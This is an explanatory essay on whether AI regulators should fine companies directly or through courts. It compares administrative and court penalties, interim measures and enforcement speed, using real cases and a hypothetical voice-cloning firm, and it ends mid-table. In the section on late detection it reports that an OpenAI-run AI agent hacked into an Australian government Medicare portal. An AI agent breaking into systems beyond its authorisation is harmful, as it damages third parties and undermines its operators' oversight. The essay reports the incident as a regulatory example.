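# Agency fines or court penalties: how AI regulators should be empowered to act against fast-moving harms

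## What an agency fine is, and how it differs from a court penalty

When a company breaks a regulatory rule, the usual punishment is a fine, which legal systems set in two main ways. For an *administrative penalty*, a government agency itself decides that the company broke the rule and sets the amount. For a *court-imposed penalty*, the agency, or a government lawyer acting for it, takes the company to court, where only a judge or jury can impose the fine. Securities, privacy and competition regulators have long experience with both.

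The EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows agencies and, in some member states, courts to impose fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to fine companies that provide *general-purpose AI models* (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities handle most other breaches. Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, a member state may have its courts impose those fines if its legal system requires it and the effect is equivalent.

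In practice, the two routes come in four arrangements. An imaginary company, Tarn, helps to distinguish them. Tarn runs an app that clones voices and lets users post the clips to a public feed. Fraudsters have started using the clips to pose as people's relatives and ask for money, and someone complains to the regulator.

### The binding agency penalty

A *binding agency penalty* is an agency fine that the company must pay unless a court suspends or annuls it. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) is a good step-by-step model. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act on services where users come across content that other users post, such as Tarn's feed.

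Officials first decide whether to open a case, and they are free to decline. They weigh how serious the harm is, whether it is continuing and what an investigation would cost. One fraudulent clip would probably not be enough, since Ofcom polices a service's safety systems rather than single pieces of content. If officials open an investigation, they can demand information from Tarn, and ignoring the demand is itself a breach.

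The official supervising the case makes the accusation in a provisional notice of contravention, which is equivalent to *preliminary findings* in EU law. The official needs only "reasonable grounds" for believing that Tarn has broken a duty, which is a fairly low bar. The notice comes with the evidence and any fine Ofcom proposes, and the final fine cannot be higher. Tarn typically gets at least 20 working days to reply in writing, or less if a continuing failure is doing significant harm. It can dispute the facts, the reading of the law and the amount. Ofcom then usually offers an oral hearing, which it aims to hold 10 to 20 working days after the written deadline.

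A senior Ofcom official who took no part in the investigation makes the decision. The test is now whether Ofcom is "satisfied" that Tarn broke its duty. For UK privacy fines, the judge in the Upper Tribunal's *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v the Information Commissioner* (2023) decided that the standard of proof for disputed facts is the civil one (more likely than not) rather than the criminal one, at least at the appeal stage. The fine can reach 10% of Tarn's qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The obvious objection to agency fines applies at this step, because the decision maker, though new to the case, has the same employer as the people who brought it.

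Much therefore depends on how judges review a fine, and two regulators with what looks like the same fining power can face very different scrutiny. Tarn can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, where, under the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the judges apply the principles of judicial review. They ask whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and do not decide the case again. They can dismiss the appeal, or quash the decision and send it back to Ofcom, but they cannot substitute their own figure. By contrast, judges who hear appeals against the UK competition authority may make any decision that the authority could have made, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *About the Tribunal*. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's AI fines under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a power EU lawyers call *unlimited jurisdiction*.

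The last step is payment, for which Ofcom's decision sets a deadline. If Tarn does nothing, it owes the money, though an appeal may delay payment. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces UK consumer law, fined the operator Euro Car Parks £473,000 for ignoring an information request, and CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* reports that the company need not pay until the High Court has decided its appeal. The fine is still binding, because the company had to go to court to postpone it.

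### The non-binding agency penalty

A *non-binding agency penalty* creates no duty to pay until the government wins a fresh trial. The leading example is the forfeiture order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, which the US Supreme Court describes in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). An American AI regulator with the same powers would send Tarn a notice of the suspected breach and the facts behind it. Tarn would answer in writing, and the regulator would then issue an order that "assesses" a penalty. Up to this point, the process might seem to Tarn much like Ofcom's.

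Tarn could then pay the fine and challenge the order in a federal appeals court, whose judges would decide questions of law afresh but accept the agency's findings of fact if the record reasonably supported them (*deferential review*). Or it could do nothing. The regulator could not seize Tarn's assets, charge interest, or hold the unpaid order against it in later proceedings. It could only refer the case to the Justice Department, which would have five years from the order to sue and could choose not to. If the department sued, the trial would be *de novo*, meaning the court would decide the facts and the law as though the agency had found nothing. The government would carry the burden of proof, and Tarn could contest everything and ask for a jury.

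The statute's verbs ("determine", "assess", "impose") are the ones a drafter would use for a binding fine, and the phone companies in the case relied on them. The justices looked instead at what the FCC could do to a company that ignored the order, and found that it could do nothing. Fines under any new AI law can be classified the same way, by asking what the agency can do to a company that ignores one. If it can do nothing, the practical drawback, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out, is that Justice Department lawyers choose which fines to pursue, and they have their own priorities and budgets.

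### The court-imposed penalty

When a court sets the penalty, the complaint and the investigation are much the same, but no agency official rules on the case. The regulator files a claim against Tarn, or asks a government lawyer to. Tarn answers it, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses, and a judge (in the United States, often a jury) decides whether Tarn more likely than not broke the law. The agency is only one party to the case, so Tarn can contest all of its claims before someone who works for neither side, and owes nothing until the court rules.

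If Tarn loses, the judge normally sets the fine, up to a legal maximum. Tarn can appeal, but higher courts review points of law closely and mostly defer to the trial court's findings of fact, not the agency's. The fine is due on judgment unless a court suspends payment.

Some systems involve both agencies and courts. Austria divides competition enforcement between administrative and judicial authorities, as its government explains in the OECD's *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024). The UK privacy regulator can impose most fines on its own authority, but it needs a court's approval first where a company handles personal data for journalistic or artistic purposes, according to Slaughter and May's *Creative differences*.

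### The agreed penalty, and the settlement under threat

An *agreed penalty* is a fine that the company accepts in a settlement, so that no one rules on a contested case. Tarn could settle at almost any point in the procedures above. To settle with Ofcom, it would have to admit the breach in a letter from its chief executive or another senior executive, stop the conduct, accept a published finding, pay the fine, and give up any appeal. Ofcom would take up to 30% off the fine if talks began before the provisional notice, up to 20% if they began after the notice but before Tarn's written reply, and up to 10% if they began after the reply. Ofcom describes this as "not a negotiation". Tarn could point out obvious factual errors, but would otherwise have to accept or reject the terms as offered. It would also lose the independent decision maker, because the official who supervised the investigation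 normally takes the final decision too.

A settlement signed under threat of a fine may not be a truly agreed penalty. The Automobile Association, a British motoring organisation, settled with the CMA over prices that left out compulsory charges until late in the purchase. According to Reed Smith's *UK CMA investigation into drip pricing*, the company refunded more than £760,000 to customers and paid £4.2 million, reduced by 40% from £7 million in return for an early admission, cooperation and a promise not to appeal. The CMA could have fined it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Formally, the result was an agency decision, since the CMA issued a final infringement notice.

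A penalty accepted under pressure still belongs with the agreed penalties, because nobody weighed two opposing cases before it was settled. Nearly every company that settles with a regulator does so under some threat. American judges tolerate much harsher bargains, as the US Supreme Court observed when it compared the phone companies' position with that of a defendant who pleads guilty for fear of a longer sentence.

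Because companies get a discount for settling, an agreed penalty is rather weak evidence that the agency got the facts right. Let *F* be the full fine, *d* the discount, and *p* the company's estimate of the chance that the fine would stand if the company contested it. Leaving legal costs aside, settling is cheaper on average when (1 − *d*)*F* is less than *pF*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − *d*. At a 40% discount, the company should settle if it puts the chance above 60%. A company that sees a one-in-three chance of clearing its name therefore does better, on average, by admitting the breach, and legal costs make settling more attractive still.

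### The daily fine for disobedience

Some fines apply only if the company ignores an order. Ofcom provisionally concluded that the online forum 4chan had failed to answer two demands for information. Its *4chan Provisional Decision Letter 1* (2025) included a proposed charge of £100 for each day the failure continued after a final decision, for up to 60 days. The daily charge would total at most £6,000, and nothing if 4chan complied at once.

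A daily fine resembles an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something, which judges can back with fines for contempt. But Ofcom sets the daily rate without asking a court, and the money falls due without a trial, so the charge is a binding agency penalty. Unusually for a fine, its purpose is to make a company obey an order, and if it works perfectly, the company complies before it owes anything. Its effect depends on how the rate compares with what the company gains each day by carrying on, and £100 a day would trouble very few AI companies. Ofcom can also combine a daily rate with a lump sum, so one decision may both punish past conduct and press for a change. EU lawyers call daily fines *periodic penalty payments*.

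### Four measures

*Speed* is the time from when the regulator learns of a harm to some binding result. The choice of result matters because the dates when a company must stop, when an agency announces a fine and when the money is finally due can be years apart.

*Accuracy* means neither fining a company that did nothing wrong nor letting a real breach go unpunished. A procedure that makes one of these mistakes rarer often makes the other more common.

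Deterrence depends on how the fine a company expects to pay compares with what it gains from the breach. Suppose a breach earns £10 million and the fine is £30 million. If regulators punish only one such breach in four, the expected fine is £7.5 million, so the company still expects to gain £2.5 million.

*Durability* is how likely a penalty is to survive a challenge in court, in whole or in part. It differs from accuracy, since a court may annul a well-founded fine over a procedural slip, or uphold a mistaken one because the judges can ask only whether the agency behaved rationally. Agreed penalties almost always survive because the company has promised not to appeal, so counting them together with contested fines overstates how well the contested ones hold up. Speed does not guarantee durability either. The UK privacy regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over children's data. In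 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the Upper Tribunal rejected TikTok's appeal on a preliminary issue and returned the case to a lower tribunal, which had yet to decide the substance.

### The case for letting AI regulators fine directly

The usual argument runs through four premises.

1. AI harms spread faster than courts act.
2. A fine is what stops them.
3. Agencies fine faster than courts.
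4. Courts can correct an agency's mistakes on appeal.

Therefore AI regulators should have the power to fine companies themselves.

Britain has already accepted something close to this for consumer law. Under the old regime, the CMA could not impose fines. It had to prove a breach in court or accept promises from businesses that wanted to avoid court (LexBlog). Since April 2025 it has been able to decide cases and set fines itself, which, according to the UK government (2025), lets it act "more swiftly and directly". But the reform is hard to use as a test of the argument, because the CMA gained the power to decide cases and the power to fine at the same time. If traders now behave better, either change could be the reason.

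The premises are also less closely connected than they seem. Premise 3 compares agencies with courts, while premise 1 is about the speed of the harm, and an agency can act much faster than a court and still be too late. Ofcom's ordinary timetable allows 20 working days for a written reply and at least 10 more before a hearing, which puts about six weeks between accusation and decision, on top of the investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives an AI provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

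Premise 4 is in some tension with premise 3, because the more thoroughly judges can re-examine a fine, the better they can correct it, but the longer everyone may wait for a final answer. Appeals also correct only one kind of mistake. A company will appeal a wrongful fine, but the victims of a breach that the agency never pursued usually have no fine to appeal.

TLT's *BEIS and CMA step up consumer protection agenda* reports that when the British government consulted on the powers of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), it found that the CMA could not act quickly for consumers and that the available sanctions were too weak to deter. Larger fines could deter better, but acting quickly may call for something else, such as an *interim measure*, a temporary order to stop or change conduct before anyone has finally decided whether it was unlawful.

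## Stopping a harm and punishing it are different powers

Premise 2 of the argument for agency fines depends on fines stopping fast-moving harms. But a fine punishes conduct that has already happened. If Ofcom fined Tarn, the voice-cloning company, for failing to control fraud on its feed last spring, fraudsters could still be using the app on the day Tarn paid. Regulators often order the company to end the breach as well, but both the order and the fine come at the end of the investigation, when most of the damage may already be done.

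An interim measure changes what a company does while the investigation runs. Even within one agency, imposing such a measure can be much faster than imposing a fine. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, restricted the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at the service. It fined OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, nineteen months later (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024).

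An agency may also hold one power without the other. Ofcom can fine Tarn on its own authority, but under the Online Safety Act only a court can order internet providers to block the app. Ireland's Data Protection Commission can decide to fine a company for a privacy breach, but it goes to the High Court to stop data processing urgently. An AI regulator with the power to fine may therefore still lack the power to stop a harm.

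### The legal test

The conditions for interim measures vary between laws, but two recur. The conduct must appear unlawful at first sight (*prima facie*), and waiting for a final decision must risk serious damage. For EU competition law, the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) lists an apparent infringement and an urgent need for protection because of a risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition". Kirkwood's *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (2026) adds proportionality, which means weighing the interests on both sides.

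Courts apply similar tests. An American judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A British judge can temporarily block a service like Tarn's if the company is probably breaking its duties and the risk to users is too serious to wait for proof of a breach.

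The word "irreparable" narrows the test a good deal. If Tarn overcharges its subscribers by £5 a month, it can refund them after the regulator wins. A pensioner who has sent her savings to a fraudster using her grandson's voice will probably never get the money back, and a fine on Tarn would not return it, since fines normally go to the state.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

A regulator that acts early will sometimes stop a lawful product, and one that waits will sometimes let an unlawful one run. A simple rule compares the two mistakes. Let *g* be the chance that the conduct is unlawful, *H* the harm done in each month of waiting if it is, and *W* the monthly cost of stopping the product if it turns out to be lawful. Waiting costs *gH* a month on average, and an order costs (1 − *g*)*W*. The regulator should act now if

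*g* × *H* > (1 − *g*) × *W*, or equivalently *g* > *W* / (*H* + *W*).

Suppose that fraud through Tarn's app costs victims €2 million a month, and that suspending Tarn when it is acting lawfully would cost its users and owners €3 million. The threshold is then 0.6, and the regulator should suspend Tarn if it puts the chance of a breach above that. At 0.7, waiting costs €1.4 million a month on average and a suspension costs €0.9 million. At 0.5, waiting costs €1 million and a suspension costs €1.5 million, so the regulator should keep investigating.

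Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because each month of waiting does more damage than is visible in that month. If every month of delay also lets fraudsters collect voice samples that they will use for years, causing a further €5 million of harm that no later order can undo, *H* rises to €7 million and the threshold falls to 30%. Harm that can be repaid raises the threshold. If Tarn could later compensate victims for half of the original €2 million, *H* would be €1 million and the regulator would need to be 75% sure.

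A wrongful stop can also do permanent harm, because a start-up that loses its users during a two-month suspension may never win them back. If *W* is €8 million and *H* is back at €2 million, the threshold is 0.8. A regulator that counts only the victims' permanent losses will order too many stops.

How confident the regulator must be depends on the scope of the order. Suppose Tarn could keep running if it checked that each voice belonged to the person uploading it. The checks would prevent €1.5 million of the €2 million in monthly fraud and cost a lawful Tarn €0.5 million. The regulator should order them if the chance of a breach is above 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25%, compared with 60% for closing the app. At a 40% chance, it should order the checks and leave the app open.

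This depends on an unbiased estimate of *g*, and investigators who have built a case tend to believe in it. If an official puts the chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.5, the order in the original example goes ahead and costs €0.5 million a month more, on average, than waiting. An independent judge might catch the error, and even if 0.7 were right, a week spent on the check would lose only about €0.1 million. With *H* at €7 million, however, the same week would lose about €0.9 million, which is a reason to let the agency act first and have someone else review the order quickly afterwards.

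The rule ignores the lawful uses that are lost when an unlawful product is stopped, though a regulator could subtract them from *H*. It also lacks the law's minimum threshold for suspicion. With a large enough *H*, the rule would favour an order even if the regulator thought a breach only 5% likely, and no regulator could call that an apparent breach.

### The Commission's emergency power over AI models

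The European Commission gave itself a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models in the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures against a provider "on grounds of urgency", where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests covered by the AI Act. A prima facie finding of infringement is enough. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". In EU product law, making a product available covers any commercial supply, so an order could probably withdraw a model already on sale as well as block a launch.

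The Commission may stop a model before it opens proceedings for a fine, and decide later whether to punish anyone. Read literally, though, Article 5(3) covers only the period before proceedings open, and the Commission's two interim orders under its current competition rules both came months after it had opened a case. The Commission would have some reason to delay the formal opening if it wanted to keep the option of an emergency stop. It could still use a separate power in the AI Act to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

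Article 5(3) is easier to satisfy than the competition test in one respect, because it requires a risk of "serious" damage and omits "irreparable". It also involves few procedural steps. The provider gets 21 days to answer and access to the Commission's documents after preliminary findings, which are part of the fining procedure. For an interim order, the regulation sets no reply period, maximum duration or review date. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a general right to be heard before an adverse decision, so the Commission would probably have to allow at least a few days for a reply.

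A provider that wanted to fight such an order would have two decent arguments. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act on evaluating models and on the procedure for fines, and a provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request a withdrawal, so the regulation only speeds up an existing power. The provider could also dispute the penalty for ignoring the order. The Act makes it an offence to ignore a measure that the Commission has requested, but it is unclear whether an interim order counts as such a measure. EU judges have not yet ruled on either point.

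Withdrawing a model would also be expensive if the Commission were wrong, because other businesses build their products on it. If a wrongful withdrawal would cost €50 million a month and the Commission were 80% sure of a breach, the rule would justify withdrawal only if the harm exceeded €12.5 million a month. Much less harm would justify a narrower order, such as one switching off a single dangerous function.

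### How quickly agencies and courts acted

The seven cases in the table give some idea of the speed. "Formal start" means the day the authority opened a case or an interim procedure, asked the company for information, or went to court.

| Case | Event behind it | Result | Days from event | Days from formal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, ChatGPT | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | Agency order, 30 March 2023 | 10 | 0 |
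| Garante, DeepSeek | Surge in downloads, January 2025 | Agency order, 30 January 2025 | Under a month | 2 |
| Irish High Court, X | X starts collecting posts to train Grok, 7 May 2024 | Promise to the court, 8 August 2024 | 93 | About 2 |
| Commission, TikTok Lite | Launch in France and Spain, April 2024 | Company suspends its rewards scheme, 24 April 2024 | Under a month | 2 |
| Commission, Broadcom | Exclusivity clauses in contracts | Agency order, 16 October 2019 | Unclear | 112 |
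| Italian competition authority, WhatsApp | New terms, 15 October 2025 | Agency order, 22 December 2025 | 68 | 27 |
| Commission, WhatsApp | New terms, 15 October 2025 | Agency order, 9 June 2026 | 237 | 187 |

The ChatGPT order followed a breach that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The order was fast because one person made it. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the Garante's president signed it alone under an emergency procedure, and that it would have lapsed unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month. It took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to respond, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

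On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, and gave them 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy (2025)). Two days later they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced an immediate stop the same day, without waiting for the deadline (Garante Privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025)).

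The court comparison comes from Ireland. The social network X had been using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order, and within days X promised the court that it would suspend its use of posts collected from 7 May to 1 August. X made the promise permanent in September, which ended the case. The judge never had to decide whether X had broken the law, so the case is weak evidence of how long a contested injunction would take. X had also been collecting the posts for three months before it made the first promise, and a court cannot easily remove data from a model already trained on it.

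The Commission got a result just as quickly over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later and in August gave a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. In the Broadcom competition case, the Commission ordered the chipmaker to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with makers of television boxes and modems. It accepted binding commitments from the company in October 2020 and closed the case without a fine.

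WhatsApp allows the closest comparison, because two authorities dealt with the same conduct. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that from 15 January 2026 it would bar rival AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating Meta's own assistant on WhatsApp. It feared lasting damage because people seldom change their habits once they have picked a service (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures* (2025)). Meta had a week to submit its arguments (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). After written briefs and a hearing, the AGCM found an apparent abuse and suspended the new terms in Italy (AGCM, *Meta AI* (2025)). It adopted the order on 22 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition Authority ordered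 Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*), 24 days before the ban was due to start.

The Commission took about seven times as long, counting from 4 December, when it formally opened a case that left Italy out. It sent Meta a formal accusation in February. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, so in April the Commission had to send another accusation covering the fee. It held an oral hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access. By then the rivals had been without it for 145 days.

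Agencies were thus both the fastest and the slowest in the table. The steps a body must complete before issuing an order seem to explain its speed better than whether it is an agency or a court. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the Commission's pace to a procedure that is largely the same as in a full infringement case, with access to documents, written argument and an oral hearing. These are only seven cases, and regulators presumably use emergency powers where the case looks easiest, so a typical urgent request may well take longer.

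Fines still matter at this stage because the threat of them makes companies obey. If Meta ignores the Commission's order, it can face a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Premise 2 is wrong about what stops a harm, but a regulator that could give orders without any penalty for ignoring them would have trouble stopping a company willing to do so.

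### Orders on thin evidence

A regulator that issues an order within days has to rely on what it knows by then. Three days after the ChatGPT order, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that it gave no reasons for the extraordinary urgency that had let the president act without the board (message quoted on a mailing list by Benedetto, 2023). The criticism is fair, because under the threshold rule a regulator needs estimates of both *H* and *g*, and a court can hardly check a claim of urgency that the regulator has not explained.

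The steps that followed limited the damage. The board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and confirmed the order on 8 April. Three days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) committed the regulator to suspending the order once OpenAI met seven conditions, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, give people ways to object and to correct errors, and ask Italian users for their age. Two further conditions, a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines. DW reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April with most of what the Garante wanted. OpenAI could have gone to court but chose to comply. Its compliance is weak evidence that the Garante was right, for the same reason that a discounted settlement is.

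The Garante's order against DeepSeek is harder to defend. Some of the evidence was strong because it came from the companies' own reply. According to Romano, one of the Garante's grounds was that the companies had appointed no representative in the EU. A company that believes EU law does not apply to it is unlikely to have appointed one, so if the law did apply, the breach was close to certain. But D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the stop as definitive, and a two-day inquiry can justify a temporary order with a review date much more easily than a permanent one.

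Judges can also step in quickly. Brazil's competition authority issued an interim order against Meta's WhatsApp terms on 12 January 2026, and a federal court suspended it shortly afterwards, Norton Rose Fulbright reports. An EU court likewise suspended the Commission's 2001 order against the health-data company IMS Health. Meta's appeal against the Commission's 2026 order, which its lawyers at Slaughter and May say it filed in August, will test whether the slower procedure produced a more durable result. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, also treat the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power.

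### Products withdrawn from a whole country

An order that looks narrow to a privacy lawyer can close a service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. A chatbot cannot avoid processing its users' data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, although the Garante had not ordered it to leave. For 29 days Italians could not lawfully use ChatGPT, though most of them had no complaint about the service.

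The Garante could have issued a narrower order on 30 March that left the service running and set a short deadline for the seven conditions it imposed on 11 April, which dealt with notices, objections and age. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have met them within a month without a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown might have been enough, as a threat was for TikTok, but if the Garante believed that children were seeing unsuitable answers every day, it had less time to find out.

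Other regulators kept their demands narrow. The Irish case concerned training Grok on certain posts, and Europeans could keep using the chatbot. TikTok Lite lost its rewards but stayed on people's phones. The WhatsApp order returned Meta to its own earlier terms. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, stressed that Meta had only to go back to "what they were doing by themselves until January this year" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). That keeps *W* low, since Meta has already shown it can run the service that way.

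Meta disagrees about the cost. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and argued that European businesses which pay for the interface would subsidise OpenAI and other large companies. The order can also last until June 2029, so Meta could have to give away a paid product for years even if it turns out to have been within its rights. The Commission's full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission insisted on free access because Meta had complied with the Italian order by charging rival chatbots in Italy, and when Meta offered rivals elsewhere in Europe access for a fee, the Commission concluded that the fee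 had the same effect as the ban. An interim order that lets the company choose how to comply may change little.

The Italian case ended without a ruling on whether Meta had broken the law. *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) and *Meta* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor) reported in June that the AGCM had closed its investigation after the European Commission extended its own to Italy in April 2026. If the Commission or the EU courts eventually side with Meta, Italy will have burdened the company for lawful conduct, and the regulator responsible will no longer have an open case.

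### A power that agencies seldom use

The WhatsApp order was only the Commission's second under competition rules that have applied since 2004, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls the power "historically underused". The legal test is part of the reason. Kirkwood cites a review for the Commission in which a Commission case manager was among those who found the standard of "serious and irreparable harm" too hard to meet. National authorities face a lower threshold, which seems to have helped the AGCM act in 27 days, though its shorter procedure must have helped too.

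Counting orders also misses the cases in which a threat was enough. Neither TikTok nor X received an interim order. X made its promise to a court, and a Dutch court later granted an injunction against Grok. Meta offered paid access two days after answering the Commission's accusation, so the threat also led Meta to make a concession, though not a sufficient one. Companies give in to such threats because they believe an order will follow, and one order in about two decades would have given them little reason to believe that. Ribera said in June that the Commission would use the power again "if similar circumstances arise".

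## Speed: how long each route takes

Premise 3 of the argument for agency fines is that agencies fine faster than courts. Whether that is true depends on which part of a case one times. Each case has four clocks:

- *Detection time* runs from the breach until a regulator learns of it.
- *Decision time* runs from then until the first ruling that the company must pay, which comes from the agency on one route and from a trial court on the other.
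- *Review time* lasts until no further appeal is possible.
- *Collection time* runs from the final ruling until the government has the money.

Premise 3 is about decision time, and an agency can decide sooner than a court but finish later. Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to fine Tarn, the voice-cloning company, and Tarn then spends 48 months challenging the fine in two levels of court. If the regulator had to sue instead, it would need 36 months to win a judgment, and Tarn's appeal would take another 18. The agency would fine Tarn two years sooner, but its fine would become final after 60 months, compared with 54 for the court penalty.

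Most companies do not fight for that long. If a share *q* of them challenge the penalty on either route, the average time to a final penalty is 12 + 48*q* months for the agency and 36 + 18*q* months for the court. The agency is faster on average when *q* is below 0.8. If 30% of companies appeal, the agency takes about 26 months on average and the court about 41. On these invented numbers, the agency always decides first, but it takes longer on average than the court to reach a final penalty against companies that appeal almost everything. Those companies probably include some of the largest AI developers.

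The final date also matters less if Tarn has to change its conduct as soon as the agency decides, because its users then gain the full two years whatever happens to the fine.

### Harms that regulators hear about late

Neither route can start until someone in authority knows about the breach. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address for public security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare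 breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament.

The email came 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

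A reporting duty would have removed only part of this delay. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach once they become aware of it. A similar rule for AI incidents would have required OpenAI to write by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The other 57 days would have remained. Nearly all of them passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, so only closer monitoring by the company would have shortened them.

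Visible harms are detected much sooner. People whose relatives have lost money to a cloned voice will complain, and journalists may notice before the regulator does. Detection is therefore likely to take longest when the harm occurs inside a company's own systems, or in the systems of a victim who has not noticed it. A faster way of fining does not shorten that time.

### American securities cases

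The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, offers the best comparison of decision times because for several years it could bring most cases either in federal court or before one of its own *administrative law judges*, agency officials who hear its cases and make the first decision. In 2010 Congress let it seek fines in-house from almost anyone, not just the firms it supervises.

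SEC officials defended the in-house route partly by arguing that it was faster. Andrew Ceresney, then head of enforcement, contrasted the in-house limit of 300 days with court cases that can drag on for years, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC enforcement chief defends using administrative law judges, avoids fiduciary*. The rules at the time gave the in-house judge 120, 210 or 300 days from the start of the case, depending on its complexity. Federal judges have no general deadline.

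The data seem to strongly support Ceresney. Zheng (2017), in *A Tale of Two Courts*, studied 484 companies and managers whose cases the SEC could have handled either in-house or in court between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. The in-house cases took about 12 days on average, and the court cases took about 202.

Twelve days is far too short for a contested hearing. Defendants settled in 99% of the in-house cases and 83% of the court cases, and Zheng thinks this difference probably explains the gap in duration. The SEC often agrees on settlement terms before it files, so an in-house case can open and close on the same day. The 12 days don't include the investigation before filing.

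The averages are also a poor guide to how long contested cases took. If every settled case had taken no time, contested cases would have averaged 1,200 days in-house (12 divided by 0.01) and about 1,190 in court (202 divided by 0.17). The true figures must be lower, because settled cases took some time. The in-house figure is also very sensitive to rounding, because about 60% of the defendants went in-house and 1% of those is roughly three people or companies. Still, Zheng's averages are compatible with contested cases taking equally long on both routes.

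In a later version of the study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues*, Zheng reports that in-house cases take about 10 days on average, nearly 27 times faster than the courts, and attributes the difference to structure and procedure, including the judges' deadlines. Settlement seems a better explanation, because a limit of 120 days or more can hardly explain why a case ends in ten.

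The SEC later lengthened its official timetable considerably, after defence lawyers complained that they could not get through the agency's investigation files in time. Under its *Amendments to the Commission's Rules of Practice* (2016), the judge's deadline runs only from the end of written argument. In a complex case the hearing can now start up to ten months after the case opens, the parties normally get up to 90 days afterwards for written argument, and the judge then has 120 days to decide. That adds up to about 17 months, plus the hearing itself, compared with 300 days before. The old schedule was faster partly because it gave defendants less time to prepare.

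A defendant can then ask the SEC's commissioners to review the judge's decision. Their guideline is to rule within eight months of the end of written argument, or ten in a complex case. According to the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026), their reviews of judges' decisions in the six months to March 2026 had a median age of 527 days, though that covers two cases at most. Appeals from the securities industry's own disciplinary bodies, which the commissioners also hear, had a median age of 404 days, and none met the guideline.

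#### Eleven years for one fine

The case of George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, shows how long the stages can take in total. The dates come mostly from the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

| Date | Event |
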